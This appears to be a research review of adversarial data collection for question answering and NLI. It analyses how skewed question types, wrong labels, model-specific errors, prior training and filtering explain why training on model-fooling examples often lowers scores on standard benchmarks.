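Adversarial training data changes scores on ordinary tests little when the training set keeps everything the writers produced. When it keeps only the questions a model answered wrong, scores often fall by several points. The changes in the first case are probably small because the models had already learned most of what a few thousand more examples about similar text could teach them. Skewed questions and wrong labels better explain the losses, because both build up when researchers keep only the questions the model answered wrong. The evidence comes mostly from experiments between 2020 and 2022 that weren't designed to separate these causes, so how much each one contributes is partly guesswork.

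### Writers stop asking what the model can answer

Suppose BERT is good at finding dates. A writer who asks when a band formed gets no bonus because BERT answers correctly, and after a few attempts will ask about something else. Questions about dates then become rare in the training data, although people often ask them. A model trained on this data has fewer examples of dates to learn from, and may even learn that a date is seldom the right answer.

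Kaushik and colleagues looked for such shifts in their validation sets, which have 1,130 questions each for the BERT group and 1,456 each for the ELECTRA group. In each row of the table, the standard and adversarial questions are about the same passages.

| Model in the loop | Kind of question | Standard | Random adversarial | Fooled-only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | "What" | 416 | 492 | 587 |
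| BERT | "Who" | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| BERT | "When" | 148 | 103 | 50 |
| ELECTRA | "What" | 542 | 619 | 641 |
| ELECTRA | About dates | 223 | 157 | 86 |

In the BERT group, asking people to fool the model reduced the number of "when" questions from 148 to 103, and keeping only the questions that fooled it reduced the number to 50. Both adversarial sets take the same number of questions from each passage, so the drop from 103 to 50 means that a "when" question fooled BERT about half as often as the writers' average question. A "what" question fooled it about a fifth more often than average.

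Kaushik and colleagues also sorted 100 questions from each set by hand. In the BERT group, 7 of the standard questions required numerical reasoning, compared with 18 of the random adversarial questions and 11 of the fooled-only ones. They suggest that writers noticed BERT's weakness with numbers and exploited it. The difference between 7 and 18 is probably real, but if numerical questions were a good way to fool BERT, they should be most common in the fooled-only sample, and they aren't. The ELECTRA group shows no such increase, with 10 standard, 9 random adversarial and 8 fooled-only questions requiring numerical reasoning.

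DROP is the one MRQA dataset on which adversarial data clearly helped, and a larger number of numerical questions can't explain the whole gain. RoBERTa scored about 7 points higher on DROP after training on random adversarial questions from the ELECTRA group than after training on standard ones, although the two samples contained about the same number of numerical questions.

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues also found fewer "when" questions in their adversarial sets than in SQuAD, and fewer answers that were dates or names. They attribute this to the models' skill at matching answer types. If a passage contains only one date, a model can answer a "when" question while understanding little else. But their writers also asked fewer "how" questions and gave fewer numeric answers, whereas writers in the ELECTRA group asked slightly more "how" questions than standard writers did (126 against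 101). The difference in "how" questions may arise because the models in *Beat the AI* had trained on SQuAD, while BERT and ELECTRA had trained on search queries, so writers may have found that different kinds of question failed to fool them.

Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe the same pressure from the writer's side in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*. All three have postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing, and they wrote 100 questions against a strong question-answering model for a workshop competition. The model was good at dates and names, even when a passage contained several other names. It often failed when a question asked both "what" and "why", or needed a long answer. One trick was to ask for the "full location" of a television show's plot, because the model tended to return the shortest possible answer.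 It answered "South Pacific Ocean", while the writers wanted the mysterious island somewhere in that ocean. They also skipped passages where they saw no way to fool the model, which can skew the subject matter too. They thought many of their successful questions were unnatural and probably useless in real applications.

When RoBERTa trained on the questions that fooled BERT instead of standard ones, its losses came mostly from choosing the wrong answer, not just the wrong boundaries. Averaged over the twelve MRQA datasets, its F1 fell by 6.6 points and its EM by 5.9. Boundary errors were a possible cause because the average answer has 2.9 to 3.2 words in the three *Beat the AI* sets and 2.6 in SQuAD. A model trained on longer answers might find the right place in the passage but select too many words, which would lower its EM without meaning that it understood less. If that were the main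 cause, F1 should have fallen less than EM.

Skewed question types probably explain only part of the loss. In the BERT group, the fooled-only set is about twice as skewed relative to the standard set as the random adversarial set is. The fooled-only set has 98 fewer "when" questions and 171 more "what" questions than the standard set, while the random adversarial set has 45 fewer and 76 more. But RoBERTa's average loss on the MRQA datasets was more than four times as large with the fooled-only set (5.9 points against 1.3). The loss need not grow in proportion to the skew, but something else probably also made the fooled-only set worse.

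Label balance can skew in the same way, as it did with the mostly harmless newspaper sentences in the German hate-speech study.

### Wrong labels collect among the successes

When a writer marks the wrong answer as correct, a model that gives the right answer counts as fooled. A dataset that keeps only the examples that fooled the model therefore includes almost every mislabelled example but leaves out most of the correctly labelled ones.

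Suppose that 5% of examples are mislabelled, that all of these fool the model, and that the model is right on 70% of the valid ones. Of 100 examples, 5 mislabelled ones and 28.5 valid ones (30% of 95) fool the model. If only these 33.5 examples are kept, about 15% of them are mislabelled, three times the original rate.

In general, if e is the share of wrong labels and a is the model's accuracy on valid examples, the share of wrong labels among the examples that fool the model is

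e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

As the model improves, a larger share of the examples that fool it are mislabelled. If 5% of labels are wrong and the model is right on 90% of valid examples, that share is 34%. This calculation slightly overstates the problem, because a model sometimes makes the same mistake as the writer.

Romero Diaz and colleagues marked the wrong answer on 2 of their 100 questions, and the software counted both as successes in fooling the model. These errors were 2% of all the questions but 4% of the 47 counted as successes. The writers were experts checking their own work, so hurried crowdworkers probably make more mistakes.

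The scoring software made more errors in the other direction, accepting wrong answers on 10 questions. For example, it accepted "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy" where the right answer was a sequel to that film, because the two answers share most of their words and so have an F1 above the threshold of 40. A fooled-only set would have left out these 10 of the 55 questions that the model really got wrong, and it would also have contained some wrong labels.

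How many wrong labels reach the training set depends on the checks, which differ a lot between studies:

- Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check about a fifth of the questions, so a bad question from a writer whose work mostly passed could stay in.
- Bartolo and colleagues reviewed a sample of each writer's tasks in *Beat the AI*. The sample was 6 tasks for someone who had done 10, 11 for someone who had done 100 and 16 for someone who had done 1,000. They disqualified 99 workers this way, but for the most prolific writers they saw less than 2% of the work.
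- Nie and colleagues had people verify the *Adversarial NLI* examples that fooled the model, but not those that the model got right.
- Wallace and colleagues had at least three workers label every hypothesis without seeing the writer's label. If all three agreed, the example stayed. Otherwise two more workers labelled it, and it stayed only if four of the five agreed. Any hypothesis that more than one worker flagged as ungrammatical or spam was removed.

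Bonuses also matter. Wallace and colleagues paid a bonus only for examples that fooled the model and passed this check, so writers couldn't earn more by mislabelling. Kaushik and colleagues paid for every question that led to a wrong prediction and checked the questions afterwards.

The results across studies fit this explanation. Training on question sets limited to examples that fooled the model, with only a sample checked, led to losses on ordinary tests. Training on the NLI data, in which every example was checked, led to no clear loss. But Wallace and colleagues, who collected the NLI data, also kept the examples that failed to fool the model and started from a model with far more training, so the checks may not be the reason for the difference.

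*Beat the AI* offers a more specific test, because RoBERTa's F1 on SQuAD fell further as the model in the loop got stronger. The drop was 3 points larger after training on questions that fooled RoBERTa than on questions that fooled BERT. Writers fooled the two models almost equally often, so if 5% of all attempts had wrong labels and all of those counted as successes, wrong labels would make up about 11% of both training sets.

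Writers may also have made more mistakes when writing questions against the stronger models. Those questions failed the answerability check more often, but perhaps only because they were harder. Wrong labels probably cause part of the loss, but they don't explain why it grew so much.

### Some examples exploit one model's errors

An adversarial question may be hard only for the model it was written to fool. Kaushik and colleagues point out that Lowell and colleagues (2019) saw a similar problem in active learning, where a model picks which unlabelled examples people label next, usually those it is least sure about. The problem arose when a different model was then trained on the data.

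Even a copy of BERT that differs only in its random seed correctly answers about a fifth of the questions that the original got wrong. For the new copy, these are ordinary questions that cost several times as much as usual. They can reduce the gains from adversarial data, but they shouldn't make a model worse than standard data would. If anything, a training set with more of them should do less harm, because it is closer to a standard one.

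The randomized study collected fooled-only sets against both BERT and ELECTRA, so their effects on RoBERTa can be compared. The table gives RoBERTa's EM on the held-out standard questions and on validation questions from the original search-query data.

| Model in the loop | Test questions | Trained on standard | Trained on random adversarial | Trained on fooled-only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
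| BERT | Standard | 74.4 | 72.5 | 67.9 |
| BERT | Search queries | 51.0 | 50.6 | 41.4 |
| ELECTRA | Standard | 77.3 | 76.5 | 75.8 |
| ELECTRA | Search queries | 55.7 | 59.8 | 55.9 |

RoBERTa scored 6.5 points lower on standard questions and 9.6 points lower on search queries when trained on questions that fooled BERT than when trained on standard data. When trained on questions that fooled ELECTRA, it scored 1.5 points lower on standard questions and the same on search queries. Random adversarial questions from the ELECTRA group raised its score on search queries by 4.1 points. They raised its score on DROP by about 7 points, compared with 13.7 for those from the BERT group.

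Both the harm and the benefit are smaller, as expected if other models didn't share most of ELECTRA's errors. RoBERTa's scores are consistent with this. After training only on the 23,100 search queries, RoBERTa scored 49.2 EM on the test questions that fooled ELECTRA, but only 7.3 on those that fooled BERT.

An unexplained gap in scores seriously complicates this evidence. The same RoBERTa model scored 64.5 on the standard questions that match the ELECTRA group's passages, but 32.7 on those that match the BERT group's. The same group of writers wrote both sets, using passages from the same pool of 10,000 and without trying to fool a model. The two collections keep different passages, but that seems unlikely to double the score. Either something else differs between them or some of the published figures are wrong, as a few others in the study clearly are. Comparisons within each collection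 are safer because they use the same test questions.

Other results suggest that most errors aren't peculiar to one model. RoBERTa improves when trained on questions that fooled BiDAF, and ALBERT improves when trained on data written to fool RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several models in the loop, so that the data depends less on any one of them.

### Earlier training leaves little to change

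A model has already learned from a large body of general text, and often from a large standard dataset, before it is trained on adversarial examples, so a few thousand of them are a small addition to its training data.

In *Beat the AI*, BERT's F1 on SQuAD varied by 8.9 points across Bartolo and colleagues' three adversarial sets when each was the only fine-tuning data, but by 0.1 points when each was added to all of SQuAD. When most of the training data comes from the same source as the test set, the rest has little effect on the score. This is probably also why the *Adversarial NLI* data barely changed RoBERTa's scores on the standard development sets.

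Standard data also reaches this limit. Wallace and colleagues found that, with standard data, accuracy on their expert test rose quickly and soon levelled off. They stopped after 20 rounds because accuracy on the validation sets was beginning to level off too.

However, a few thousand new examples may not improve a model's score even when it has a lot left to learn. After training on standard questions, RoBERTa scored below 40 EM on SearchQA, RACE, DROP and TextbookQA, yet adversarial data helped little or not at all on any of them except DROP.

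A likely reason is that all the new questions, both adversarial and standard, were about the openings of Wikipedia articles. Test sets based on school exams, film plots and quiz clues use other kinds of text. Training on more kinds of text helps. In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on Natural Questions and tested it on six question-answering datasets from other sources. Adding five more training datasets, including news, trivia and quiz questions, raised its average exact-match score from 32.9 to 42.7, with gains on all six tests. The added datasets also brought more examples, so we can't tell from this result whether variety or quantity mattered more.

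Earlier training explains why gains are small, but not why scores sometimes fall. When Kaushik and colleagues added only the questions that had fooled the model to a training set of 23,100 search queries, RoBERTa's average score on the MRQA datasets fell by 4.4 points.

### What theory promises

In general, adversarial data is not guaranteed to help on new test sets. Kaushik and colleagues, citing a 2010 impossibility theorem, note that without further assumptions, no method can learn a classifier that withstands every change in the data. They say that few language-processing papers state their assumptions. Most implicitly assume that each input has one right answer and that the rule linking inputs to answers is the same in every dataset, so that only the mix of inputs changes, a change known as *covariate shift*.

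Under these assumptions, asking writers to fool a model only changes how often each kind of input appears in the training data. If the model is flexible enough and has seen enough examples of each kind, it learns the same rule with either mix. Changing the mix helps only on kinds of input that the model had too few examples of.

Suppose there are only two kinds of question, ordinary and tricky, and that 95% of the questions people ask in practice are ordinary. Suppose also that a model answers 90% of the questions of a given kind correctly if it has trained on at least 2,000 examples of that kind, and 50% otherwise.

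| Training set | Ordinary examples | Tricky examples | Score on ordinary questions | Score on tricky questions | Score on a realistic mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 standard | 9,500 | 500 | 90% | 50% | 88% |
| 10,000, half of them tricky | 5,000 | 5,000 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10,000 fooled-only | 500 | 9,500 | 50% | 90% | 52% |
| 100,000 standard | 95,000 | 5,000 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
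| 100,000 standard + 10,000 fooled-only | 95,500 | 14,500 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Making half of the small training set tricky raises the score on tricky questions by 40 points, but raises the score on the realistic mix by only 2, from 88 (0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 50) to 90. A training set that is almost entirely tricky sharply lowers the score on ordinary questions. Once the standard set is large, it already contains enough tricky questions, so adding adversarial ones changes nothing.

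The numbers are invented, and real learning curves are smooth. But the example reproduces much of the pattern in the experiments: large gains on adversarial tests, small gains on ordinary tests, and losses from fooled-only data that disappear when there is plenty of ordinary data.

One result from the randomized study doesn't fit this explanation. On standard questions, RoBERTa scored 67.9 EM after training on the 11,330 questions that had fooled BERT. If the explanation held for search queries, adding 23,100 of them to the training set should have raised the score or left it unchanged, but the score fell to 58.3. Adding the same queries to 11,330 standard questions barely changed RoBERTa's score, from 74.4 to 75.0.

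A plausible explanation is that the two sources follow different rules about what counts as the right answer. For example, the people who marked answers to search queries may have included more or fewer words than the crowdworkers did. A model trained on search queries and trick questions could then answer an ordinary question as if it were a search query. F1 fell less than EM (6.3 points against 9.6), so part of the drop came from answers that began or ended in the wrong place.

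Kaushik and colleagues warn that neither assumption is true of prediction problems in general. Adversarial writing may push writers towards cases where the rule is unclear. SQuAD crowdworkers had to select the shortest span that answers the question, but the writers who asked for the "full location" wanted a longer one, so their question fooled the model partly by changing what counted as a complete answer.

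Adversarial data did best in the study by Wallace and colleagues, who took more care to keep labels consistent. They used only two labels, entailed or not entailed, because people often disagree about whether a hypothesis is neutral or contradicts the premise. This, along with checks on every label, brought their data closer to following a single rule.

The argument also depends on the model being able to fit both kinds of question. BiDAF couldn't, and fitting each tricky example may make such a model less accurate on ordinary ones.

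### Removing easy examples after collection

The usual argument for adversarial data is that it contains fewer annotation artifacts, so the model has to learn the task. If that were enough, automatically removing the easy examples from an existing dataset should help too.

Gokhale and colleagues tested this approach on NLI, question answering and images of handwritten digits. Their filter, AFLite, removes the examples that simple classifiers easily get right, much as Phang and colleagues did with test sets, on the theory that these are the most likely to contain artifacts. They adapted the method for question answering by training models to predict the answer from the passage alone and keeping the questions on which these models did worst. Each filtered set had a tenth of the original examples.

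| Task and model | Test | All the data | Filtered to 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NLI, RoBERTa trained on SNLI | SNLI (accuracy) | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| NLI, RoBERTa trained on SNLI | Average of ten out-of-distribution tests (accuracy) | 61.7 | 65.8 |
| Question answering, BERT trained on Natural Questions | Natural Questions (EM) | 63.8 | 49.6 |
| Question answering, BERT trained on Natural Questions | Average of six out-of-distribution tests (EM) | 32.9 | 21.4 |
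| Digits, a small image classifier | Average of three out-of-distribution tests (accuracy) | 46.0 | 33.7 |

Filtering lowered scores on all six out-of-distribution question-answering tests and all three digit tests. On NLI it raised the average by 4 points, but the whole gain came from the three parts of HANS, the word-overlap test, where accuracy rose by 6, 18 and 17 points. This suggests that the model relied less on word overlap after filtering. The average on the other seven NLI tests was 68.4 both before and after filtering, and RoBERTa lost 27 points on SNLI itself.

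The filter may do more harm in question answering because there are fewer artifacts to remove. Bartolo and colleagues chose SQuAD partly because models that see only the passage or only the question do poorly on it, whereas a classifier that sees only the hypothesis gets two thirds of SNLI right. Where artifacts are rare, most of the easy examples that a filter removes are good examples of the task. Gokhale and colleagues saw a similar effect in a made-up problem with points on a plane. The filter removed the clusters that carried the artifact, but it also emptied whole sectors of the plane, and the classifier did worse on new points.

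Fooled-only question sets resemble filtered ones, since both leave out whatever a model finds easy, and both led to losses on most ordinary tests. But the filtered sets were also a tenth the size of the originals, which may explain some of their losses, since smaller sets usually train worse models. Gokhale and colleagues compared filtered sets with random samples of the same size only for digits, where the random samples gave better out-of-distribution accuracy. For question answering, there is only weak evidence that size doesn't fully explain the losses. In the randomized study, BERT averaged 20.2 EM on the MRQA datasets whether it trained on all 23,100 search queries or on half of them, but a 90% cut is much larger than that.

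Dataset size can't explain the results of Bowman and colleagues. Their new writing protocols produced NLI datasets that were equally large and had fewer artifacts, but models trained on them did worse. Filtering at least improved performance on HANS, but the 20 rounds of adversarial writing by Wallace and colleagues did not. Having fewer artifacts evidently doesn't determine whether a dataset transfers well.
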